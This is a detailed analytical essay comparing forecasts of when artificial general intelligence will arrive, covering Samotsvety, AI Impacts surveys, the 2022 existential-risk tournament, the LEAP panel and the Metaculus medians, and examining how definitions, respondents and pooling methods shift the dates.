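| Holden Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| All five, weighted | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

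Cotra and Karnofsky are researchers who had published their own timelines. The eight staff gave the Samotsvety forecast the largest weight on average, and five of them gave it the largest weight individually. Its weights ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. Two people gave more weight to Cotra's timeline, and one gave more to Metaculus.

These weights are the opinions of Epoch's respondents, most of whom, Epoch says, were familiar with Samotsvety and Metaculus and had fairly high trust in both. Epoch and Samotsvety were on good terms. Samotsvety refers to "our colleagues at Epoch", and Epoch thanks Yagudin for comments on the review. The 0.40 reflects reputation among specialists, and nobody has tested it against AGI outcomes.

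The five models gave much lower probabilities. Epoch's weighted average of them is 8% by 2030 and 27% by 2050, with a median of 2089. Half the weight went to Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computing power AGI would need by comparison with brains and evolution, then projects when developers could afford it. Epoch thinks the judgment-based forecasters were probably extrapolating from recent progress in machine learning, which would explain much of the gap. The team's explanation of why it changed its mind is consistent with this.

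Epoch's figures for Samotsvety differ from those in the team's post because Epoch first fitted a smooth curve to each member's answers and then combined the curves using the geometric mean of odds. If straight lines connect each member's stated points instead, both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds reach 50% in about 2040 or 2041, so Epoch's later median of 2043 must come from the smooth curves rather than the pooling.

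Epoch says its method is analogous to one that uses gamma curves. Such a curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't pass through all six of a member's answers, and it always climbs to 100% eventually. Epoch puts the team's 10% date at 2024, although no member gave a year before 2025. It gives 89% by 2100, whereas pooling the members' own answers gives 82%. It puts the 90% date at 2104, about 120 years before the members' median answer when "never" is counted. The fitting seems to have removed most of the doubt that F1 and F6 had about AGI ever arriving. Epoch warns that its extrapolations won't capture some important aspects of what forecasters believe.

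The choice of version makes little difference to the chance of AGI by 2030 or 2050, but the members' own answers are the better guide for dates after 2100.

### Objections to the definition

A Turing test may be the wrong thing to forecast. Samotsvety concedes that judges might still identify machines by small quirks long after those machines had become hugely valuable. Critics also point out that a machine might pass the test and have little effect on the world. Some would prefer forecasts of economic growth or world energy use, which anyone can check every year.

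The instruction to read the definition "in spirit" addresses the first problem. A forecaster who expects AI to do nearly everything people can do by 2035, but to keep failing the test until 2045 because of a habit that gives it away, can answer 2035. But then nobody knows exactly which event the eight forecasters were predicting, and each may have been predicting a different one. The forecast also becomes hard to score. If a machine fails a well-run test in 2035, the members can say that it met the spirit of the definition, and Samotsvety has no administrator to rule on it, as Metaculus does.

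Samotsvety was forecasting a capability. Readers who care about economic impact can instead use the team's 2022 round, where the 20-year question was about transformation, which gives 32% by 2042 rather than about 52%. The difference is big enough that anyone quoting the team should say which definition they mean.

### Objections to the choice of forecasters

Samotsvety didn't pick its eight forecasters at random. It acknowledges that members who found AI important or interesting may have been more likely to take part. Such people may also expect AGI sooner. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, says that Samotsvety's members as a whole are "selected for interest in AI" compared with other superforecasters.

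Another group of strong forecasters reached very different conclusions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* covers a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The analysis lists this near the Samotsvety figure of 31%. The questions are different, and Bostrom might be slow to affirm that AGI exists, but that can hardly explain a thirtyfold gap. Good short-run records evidently don't lead forecasters to the same view of AGI, and how interested they are in AI is an obvious candidate for what does.

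The team notes in its defence that nearly the same people took part in both rounds. This suggests that new enthusiasts didn't cause the increase, but the group may have consisted of enthusiasts in both rounds.

Lifland has a better argument, which is that people interested in AI know more about it. In the 2022 post he ranked the sources he would defer to on AI risk. He put individuals with good judgment who had spent a lot of time on the subject first, his own team second and superforecasters third, but admitted he was biased about the last two. He gave little weight to Metaculus because he guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He also gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, saying that most researchers don't see forecasting powerful AI as their job and many don't have great judgment.

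This is a reasonable case for informed forecasters, but they may still share a bias. Most of the team had studied the same report on the danger from advanced AI together. People who think AGI is centuries away seldom write long reports about it, so even a conscientious reader will see more arguments that it will come sooner.

The members' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. In 2022, their probabilities of AGI within 20 years ranged from 10% to 70%. The straight-line curves for 2023 give a range of about 36% to 63% by the same date. The post says that members met to discuss their predictions, but not whether they recorded their numbers before or after talking. The range may have narrowed because members learned from one another, because they didn't want to stand out, or because those with the most extreme views had left.

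### The supposed update of January 2026

Several press reports from 2026 present these figures as new. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* says that in a "January 2026 update" the team gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041. TechBullion also describes a January 2026 update, with eight forecasters. The month, the number of forecasters and the probabilities match the January 2023 post.

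Samotsvety's website has no such update. Its news feed, generated on May 11, 2026, lists posts back to 2021, and the last one on AGI dates is from January 24, 2023. A February 2026 copy of the blog index shows the same thing. The team could have published a forecast elsewhere, but the exact match makes a wrong year by far the most likely explanation.

Misdating the forecast from January 2023 to January 2026 makes "10% by 2026" a much stronger claim, because it would have covered about twelve months instead of almost four years. The wrong date also makes it look as if the team kept its median at exactly 2041 after watching three years of rapid progress.

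As of October 2026, the forecasts are more than three and a half years old and predate OpenAI's release of GPT-4. A simple correction for the time that has passed is to remove the roughly 10% probability that the members gave to AGI arriving by the end of 2026 and rescale the rest. If 2026 ends without AGI in the team's sense, this lowers the chance of AGI by 2030 from about 30% to 23% and moves the pooled median from 2040 or 2041 to about 2044. But the members would surely also want to consider AI's progress since 2023, which could easily outweigh this correction.

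In the newest forecast on the site, seven Samotsvety members estimated the chance that various catastrophes, including AI, would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade (Samotsvety, 2024). The forecast gives no new date for AGI.

Lifland was later involved in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. 80,000 Hours reports that its accompanying forecast gave "superhuman coders" roughly a 25% chance of arriving in 2027. FutureSearch, which tracks the AGI timelines of prominent forecasters, reports that Lifland then moved his expected dates later. It also reports that everyone on its list who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

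The AI 2027 team now revises its forecasts regularly. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the team's timelines had become slightly shorter. Its main milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A system could reach that milestone and still fail a Turing test, so forecasts of it can't be treated as an updated Samotsvety forecast. They also come from one of Samotsvety's founders working with a different group, and the other seven forecasters from 2023 may not agree with him.

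## How expert surveys and panels arrive at a date

Samotsvety's forecast came from eight people who already worked together and chose to take part. Expert surveys and panels start with a rule about whom to invite, so it is clearer whose opinion the results represent. But those results don't agree any better, with median dates ranging from the early 2040s to the end of the century. One survey produced two dates 56 years apart.

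### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach who has published in a set of leading AI venues. The set was two machine learning conferences in 2016 and 2022, and has been five conferences and a journal since 2023. The table takes its 2016 response figures from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), later results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the latest round's results from Portfolio.

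| Round | Invited | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | – | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey was much larger than the latest one, although *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the latest as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. In the latest round, 2,052 people replied, or 10% of those invited, compared with 15% in 2023 and 21% in 2016. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

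A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague. In 2023, the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

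AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of people who hadn't answered. The peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results reports that most groups responded at similar rates, but people who had studied for their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond. Those who did respond expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else, so full participation would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

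Checks like these can't correct for the choice of whom to survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, since pessimists are less likely to make a career in it. AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. If company researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, the survey's date is later than the field as a whole would give.

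### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on a probability curve. Half give the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half give the probability within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts then fits a gamma curve to each person's points and takes the arithmetic mean of all the curves.

The simplest gamma curve gives the probability of arrival within t years as 1 − e^(−t/θ), where a larger θ makes the probability rise more slowly. The general form has a second adjustable number that lets the curve stay low for some years before it climbs.

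Suppose two researchers, Priya and Tomas, give answers that fit the simple form, with θ = 10 for Priya and θ ≈ 224 for Tomas.

| Within | Priya | Tomas | Average curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 63% | 4% | 34% |
| 20 years | 86% | 9% | 48% |
| 50 years | 99% | 20% | 60% |
| Curve reaches 50% after | 7 years | 155 years | 23 years |

The average curve reaches 50% after 23 years, which is far from what either of them believes. Tomas never mentioned 155 years. He may think AGI will probably never arrive, but the fit leaves out that doubt and gives him a median date anyway, as with Epoch AI's smooth curves for Samotsvety.

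Surveyed experts disagree widely about when full automation will be feasible. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses answers from the 2023 expert survey, combining the question about tasks with the one about occupations. The median expert gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

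The same survey's headline result was a 50% chance by 2047. Some of the difference comes from including the occupations question, which gets much later answers, and some from reporting the median expert instead of the mean curve, because a minority of very confident people can pull a mean well above the median. The published summaries don't show how much each change contributes, but the typical researcher may put the chance by 2047 well below 50%.

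Few respondents seem to realise how much their forecasts differ. When AI Impacts asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

AI Impacts planned to use the reanalysis code for later rounds. If it did so for the December 2024 answers, some of the drop from 2047 to 2042 may come from the new analysis rather than a change of opinion. Smaller code changes and better data cleaning have already moved the 2022 result from 2059, the date AI Impacts first published, to 2060.

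### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two ways of asking for points on the curve give different results, though they should give the same one. In 2023, respondents who named years gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2040, while those who named probabilities gave the same chance by 2057. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so the 17-year gap can't come from a difference between the groups.

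The earlier rounds show the same pattern. This may be because people are reluctant to commit themselves in either format. A cautious researcher asked for the chance within 20 years may say 30%, because a higher number feels bold. If she were asked instead when the chance will reach 50%, she might say 20 years, because a date in the 2070s feels too remote to predict. She sees only one of the questions, so she doesn't notice that her answers would contradict each other.

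AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate and gives them equal weight, so the 2047 headline depends on that weighting. A survey that used only one version would have reported 2040 or 2057, and its readers would have had no reason to suspect that the wording mattered so much.

This is a concern for other surveys too, including those that ask the question in only one way. In a related study that AI Impacts cites, college graduates' estimates of the risk of a catastrophe from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them is probably smaller.

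### Tasks and occupations

The largest framing effect in the AI Impacts surveys comes from whether the question asks about every task ("high-level machine intelligence") or every occupation ("full automation of labor"). Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

In every round, respondents have put full automation of labor decades later than high-level machine intelligence, with gaps of 77, 104, 69 and 56 years. Full automation should come no later, because jobs consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 the one about occupations. AI Impacts also chose these groups at random.

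AI Impacts says it doesn't know the reason, but suggests several. One is that only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so someone who expects a war or a collapse might give a later date for occupations. This probably isn't the main reason. If the curve for tasks climbs evenly from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, it is at about 30% in 2037, when the curve for occupations is at only 10%. For disruption alone to explain this gap, respondents would have to think there was roughly a two-in-three chance that it would stop AI from reaching that level by 2037.

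Another possibility is that respondents think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey has some evidence against this, since respondents evidently don't expect only manual jobs to be among the last automated. Before the question about full automation, they named a job that they thought machines would be among the last to take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

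That lead-in may itself be the cause. Respondents who get the occupations question first estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an even harder job, so they reach the main question with a particular obstacle in mind. The question about tasks has no lead-in, so it is easier to answer from a general impression of how fast AI is moving. Some respondents may also take "full automation" to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

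If concrete examples make people more careful, the later date deserves more attention than it gets. But dwelling on one difficult job may just as easily make people exaggerate how long it will last. Another inconsistency in the survey suggests that the date for tasks isn't well thought out either. In 2023, respondents gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics within 27 years, three years later than their date for every task. Mathematicians occasionally solve such problems, so a machine better than people at every task should be able to as well.

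Distant dates also change much more between survey rounds than nearer ones. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. In the same two surveys, the dates for 32 narrower milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the two rounds, and respondents seem to have changed their general outlook much more than their opinions about particular skills.

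### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which, unlike a survey, required participants to defend their opinions. Over four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes and answered some questions about AI progress. They first made forecasts individually and then worked in teams. The institute designed the incentives to reward both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

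Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament's organisers hoped experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute judgment, and the two groups would converge.

Two questions were about AGI. The first was how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The second was when a single AI system would pass four tests. These were like the tests in Metaculus's harder question, but with the Atari game from the easier question in place of the model car. The table shows the median answers from the institute's analysis on the EA Forum.

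| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Four tests passed (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035–2120) |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029–2097) |
| Experts on AI | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029–2100) |

These figures come from far fewer people than the 169 who took part. Between 27 and 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question. Only five of those experts specialised in the subject, so the 9% for 2030 is one person's answer. Somewhat more people answered the question about the four tests, with 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts.

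*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" across the tournament, despite months of debate and millions of words. The two groups disagreed most about the risks from AI. When forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, they were still 14 years apart on the date for the four tests.

The teams' written summaries suggest why. One team said its members differed mainly in whether they projected from the impressive models of the previous year or two or gave more weight to about 75 years of over-optimistic predictions about AI. Another team reported that some members thought scaling up existing methods would be enough, while forecasters elsewhere called those methods a dead end. Nobody could settle such a disagreement by looking up a fact, because each side already knew about the recent models and the failed predictions. They disagreed about which should count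 for more.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later brought together people concerned about AI risk and sceptics, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that neither side changed its views much. The answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would be expected to close only about 1 percentage point of a 20-point gap. The project was about the chance of catastrophe, not the date of AGI, but people's views on the two probably depend on some of the same judgments.

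Persistent disagreement can also be useful. Groups that talk until they agree may simply be giving in to their most confident members, and the tournament's forecasters evidently didn't. But the tournament produced two answers instead of one, so readers have to decide whom to believe.

The superforecasters' own view is also unclear, because their answers differed between the tournament and a later survey. In the tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. In the later survey, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, despite the later date, while the experts gave 25%. That survey used a more demanding definition, which required cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or transform the world as profoundly. It also had no teams or rewards for accuracy, and more than twice as many superforecasters answered it. Those who chose to answer the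 AGI question during the tournament may have been the ones who took AGI most seriously. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the definition and how much from the larger group.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, LEAP, surveys the same people repeatedly. Its experts include computer scientists, people who work in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. Early on, the panel had 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

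Asking the same people twice shows whether their opinions have changed. The institute asked about AI's effect on society by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. On Nate Silver's scale, which goes up to 10, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. AI Impacts draws a new sample each time, so its results could change partly because different people answered.

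LEAP's experts also disagree widely. The institute asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. The median answer was 60%, according to Murphy and colleagues. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less.

The AGI question came in the spring 2026 wave. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

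- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote in the same post gives another version of the definition, in which a commercial system beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a higher standard than the main definition's 90th percentile, so any panelists who had it in mind would have given later dates.

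Because the question depends on the panel's verdict, someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks the panel will take three years to accept it should answer 2048. The project is due to run for only three years, so the institute would have to bring back the panel, or assemble a similar one, to hold a vote in the 2040s.

Questions about other panelists' opinions have caused confusion. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded its report and the post summarising it after readers pointed out that an early LEAP question had asked panelists to predict what the others would say. Predicting a panel's answer isn't the same as giving one's own opinion, though a forecaster who respects the panel may give the same number for both.

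### What the condition does to the date

The published medians, 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Both groups gave that a median 80% chance, so the experts' overall chance by 2050 is only about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. For the experts, that happens in 2057 or 2058 if the conditional chance rises evenly between their median and upper quartile. If the superforecasters' conditional chance rises at the same pace, their overall median would be about 2054 or 2055.

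The size of this correction depends heavily on the chance that AGI arrives before 2100. The next table varies that probability and holds the experts' conditional dates fixed.

| Chance of agreement before 2100 | Conditional probability needed | Overall median date |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 53% | about 2052 |
| 90% | 56% | 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 2057 or 2058 |
| 70% | 71% | 2063 |
| 60% | 83% | after 2065 |
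| below 50% | – | none before 2100 |

A panel could therefore become much more sceptical about AGI while its published median stayed at 2050.

Multiplying the two chances is exact for one person's answers but not for medians of separate answers. Here are two panels of three experts, both with a median chance of 80% before 2100 and a median conditional chance of 50% by 2050.

| Expert | First panel | Second panel |
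|---|---|---|
| A | 95% × 50% = 47.5% | 95% × 10% = 9.5% |
| B | 80% × 90% = 72% | 80% × 90% = 72% |
| C | 40% × 10% = 4% | 40% × 50% = 20% |
| Median overall chance by 2050 | 47.5% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians of the two answers gives 40% for both panels, but the median of the experts' own overall forecasts is 47.5% in one panel and 20% in the other. Multiplying the medians gives the exact median forecast if the experts rank in the same order on both answers. They probably come close to this, since people who are confident that AGI will come this century tend to expect it sooner. The institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

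### Why the dates differ

The table puts the three designs beside Metaculus's harder question.

| Forecast | Who answered | What has to happen | How the answers become one date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI (October 2025) | about 1,800 users | One system passes four set tests | Average of curves, recent ones weighted more | June 2033 |
| AI Impacts (December 2024) | Published AI researchers | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | Average of fitted curves, at least until 2023 | 2042 |
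| 2022 tournament, four tests | 23–24 experts, 32–34 superforecasters | One system passes four similar tests | Median answer | 2046 and 2060 |
| LEAP (spring 2026) | Experts and superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median answer, assuming it happens before 2100 | 2050 and 2047 |

Definitions clearly explain some of the spread. In the tournament, the same groups answered two AGI questions by the same method. If the probability the superforecasters gave to Bostrom affirming AGI rises evenly between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years later than their date for the four tests. For the experts, the gap is about 10 years. The comparison is rough because not everyone answered both questions.

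But differences in definition can't explain all of the spread. When the tournament closed in October 2022, the Metaculus median was 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. The tournament's four tests were between the two in difficulty, so forecasters who agreed with Metaculus users should have given a date between 2028 and 2040. Instead, the experts said 2046 and the superforecasters said 2060.

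The gap between Metaculus and the experts must therefore come from the respondents or the method. Within the tournament, changing the respondents moved the date by 14 years, so a difference in respondents could account for the whole gap. The way forecasts are combined could also contribute, because Metaculus averages whole curves and gives recent forecasts more weight, while the institute took the median of the answers. One tournament team cited the Metaculus forecasts in its written reasons for expecting AGI sooner, so ignorance of them doesn't explain the gap.

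Definitions can't easily explain why LEAP's date for AGI is later than AI Impacts'. AI Impacts requires machines to beat people at *every* task, including physical ones, at a lower cost than human workers. LEAP covers only non-physical work and allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's version of AGI should therefore arrive first, but its experts' date is 2050, or the later 2050s once the condition is removed, compared with 2042 for AI Impacts.

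Two details of LEAP's question push its date later. The AGI has to be on sale, whereas AI Impacts asks only whether machines could do the work, and most of the panel has to agree that the AGI exists. These requirements seem unlikely to add 15 years or more, because companies would have a strong incentive to sell a machine that did every task more cheaply than people. LEAP's experts also include economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than published machine learning researchers do. AI Impacts' averaging can also produce an earlier date than the median answer would, as the reanalysis of its 2023 survey suggests.

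Nobody has published a comparison that would separate these explanations. AI Impacts randomly assigns different wordings to its respondents, so the effects of framing are clear. To measure the effect of who responds, someone would have to ask the LEAP panel and AI Impacts' respondents the same question and pool both sets of answers the same way.

The superforecasters' dates are the hardest to interpret. In 2022, their date for passing the four tests was 14 years later than the experts' date, but in 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than LEAP's experts did. The superforecasters may have changed their minds more as AI improved, which would fit their larger move on the scale of AI's impact. But the 2022 experts specialized in various threats to humanity, and LEAP recruited a different mix of people, so the order may have reversed because LEAP's experts are more cautious than the 2022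 group.

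## How the Metaculus dates have moved since 2020

In spring 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI an even chance of arriving by mid-2057. Their latest median is November 2030. Nearly all of that change came within about a year, and since the end of 2024 the date has moved later as often as earlier.

Most of the medians below come from saved copies of two Metaculus question pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). The oldest come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news report from the spring or early summer of 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has a copy from February 2026. The median for September 4, 2026 comes from a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

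For weakly general AI:

| Date of reading | Median | Quartile range | Years ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | 30 | The Decoder |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | – | 20 | The Decoder |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | – | 5–6 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | – | under 3 | The Decoder |
| 2024 | October 21, 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | about 3 | Metaculus |
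| December 2024 | December 11, 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 | 2.0 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 1.8 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 19, 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 1.7 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | – | 2.0 | Anthony's Metaculus page |
| March 2026 | April 11, 2028 | – | 2.1 | Metaculus |
| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | – | 2.1 | Metaculus |
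| October 2026 | September 3, 2027 | September 23, 2026 to November 1, 2029 | 0.9 | Metaculus |

For general AI:

| Date of reading | Median | Quartile range | Years ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About spring 2022 | mid-2057 | – | 35 | The Decoder |
| October 31, 2022 | 2040 | – | 17–18 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | – | about 8.5 | The Decoder |
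| 2024 | November 29, 2031 | June 2027 to April 2042 | 7–8 | Metaculus |
| December 2024 | January 1, 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 7.0 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | April 4, 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | 6.9 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 7.6 | Anthony's Metaculus page |
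| February 26, 2026 | April 2033 | – | 7.1 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 15, 2026 | September 2032 | – | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 26, 2026 | October 2032 | – | 6.2 | Metaculus |
| September 4, 2026 | February 2033 | – | 6.4 | AI Futures Project |
| October 2026 | November 8, 2030 | March 26, 2028 to October 2036 | 4.0 | Metaculus |

Two of the dates in the first column are less certain than the rest. The 2024 copies are undated, and their year is a guess based on their slightly smaller numbers of forecasters. The newest copy is also undated, and its October label comes from a search index. Someone must have saved it after mid-May 2026, because it shows a question about Italian gas storage on May 15 as resolved. Its lower quartile for weakly general AI is September 23, 2026, which would make more sense on a page from early summer than on one from October, when that date had already passed.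 But if the page is from early summer, both medians must have dropped sharply after March and recovered by July 26. An October date requires only one large move, so it is the simpler explanation, though not a certain one.

### The fall of 2022 and 2023

The easier question's median was already unstable before 2022. It started at 2050, when the question had about 20 forecasters. People who discussed the chart at the time reported a median of about 2032 in late 2020 and 2047 in October 2021.

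Both medians then fell sharply between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, mostly before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The median for weakly general AI had gone from 2042 to 2028 by the end of October, which was about 14 of the 17 years it moved over the whole period. The median for general AI had moved about 17 of its 26 years by then.

The timing fits the AI research of early 2022 better. That April, the easier question's median fell by six years to 2036, and forecasters cited several new papers, including one on Google's language model PaLM. The harder question's median fits less clearly. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one reader noticed that it moved later throughout 2021 and seemed to reverse in December, two months or more before the best-known papers. Another thought the data too noisy to identify the month, and suggested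 that early work on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, might have contributed.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 better explain the second, smaller part of the fall than the first. Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), published ten days after GPT-4 came out, reported forecasts of a little over two years for weakly general AI and about ten for general AI. The Decoder also considered progress in language models the probable cause. The forecast for general AI moved from 2040 to 2031 in those months, and it is hard to think of another cause for so large a change.

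### What an uneventful year does to the median

A median date can move later without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives within t years is 1 − 0.9^t, which reaches 50% after about 6.6 years. If a year passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, she still thinks the chance is 10% a year. Her median is therefore still about 6.6 years away, which makes the date a year later than before.

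| At the start of | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | mid-2033 | 34% |
| 2028 | mid-2034 | 27% |
| 2029 | mid-2035 | 19% |
| 2030 | mid-2036 | 10% |

If forecasters give AGI the same chance of arriving each year until it does, their median date moves one year later with every uneventful year. When the median stays in the same calendar year, they are therefore forecasting a shorter wait than before, which requires some encouraging news.

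The forecasts for weakly general AI followed this pattern closely from December 2024 to July 2026. Over those nineteen months the median date moved back by about twenty months, so it was roughly two years away at both the start and the end of the period. Forecasters were about as confident as before that weakly general AI was two years off, although the shift from 2026 to 2027 to 2028 would look like a loss of confidence in AI to anyone who saw only the dates.

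The same arithmetic largely explains why forecasters, as Ethan Mollick complained, expected weakly general AI no sooner than they had before ChatGPT. In October 2022, the median date was five or six years away. By March 2026, a median still that far away would have fallen in 2031 or 2032, but the actual median was April 2028.

In real forecasts, the chance of arrival varies from year to year. In August 2025, the crowd gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by January 9, 2026, less than five months later, but put the 75% mark at June 2030. When a forecast curve rises fast and then flattens like this, its median should move back by more than a year in an uneventful year. Once January 9 had passed without an announcement, the new median should have been the date at which the old curve reached 62.5%. That date falls between the middle and the end of 2028, depending on how one draws the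 curve between the quartiles. The actual median in March 2026 was a little earlier, so the crowd had moved its date back by a year, which was less than the passage of time alone would justify.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The shift to later dates on the general AI question in 2025 was a real change of opinion. Between February and October, the median moved from April 2030 to June 2033, a delay of more than three years. Some of this was a return to normal, because the February median was unusually early. The October median was seventeen months later than the median in December 2024.

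FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford among those whose dates moved later alongside Metaculus's. It links this shift to a period when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini were leading, and the return to earlier dates in 2026 to Anthropic's progress. It rightly doesn't argue strongly for this explanation, since an "era" of AI companies can be matched to almost any chart after the fact.

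In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained why two of them now expected the Automated Coder, their milestone for AI that replaces software engineers, well over a year sooner than before. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, had published updated results. The data now included newer models, and the forecasters had shortened their estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the level he thought AI would have to reach for the milestone.

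Metaculus's median for general AI moved seven months earlier in under three weeks that spring, from April 2033 on February 26 to September 2032 on March 15. The same news may have caused this, but the forecasters left little record of their reasons. Metaculus lets users propose "key factors" and vote on how strong they are. Between the two dates, a Chinese war with Taiwan went from 83 votes to 84 and strong American regulation from 50 to 52, and no factor on the list mentioned a new model. The page also labelled both factors, and a funding collapse, as making AGI arrive earlier, which is presumably backwards.

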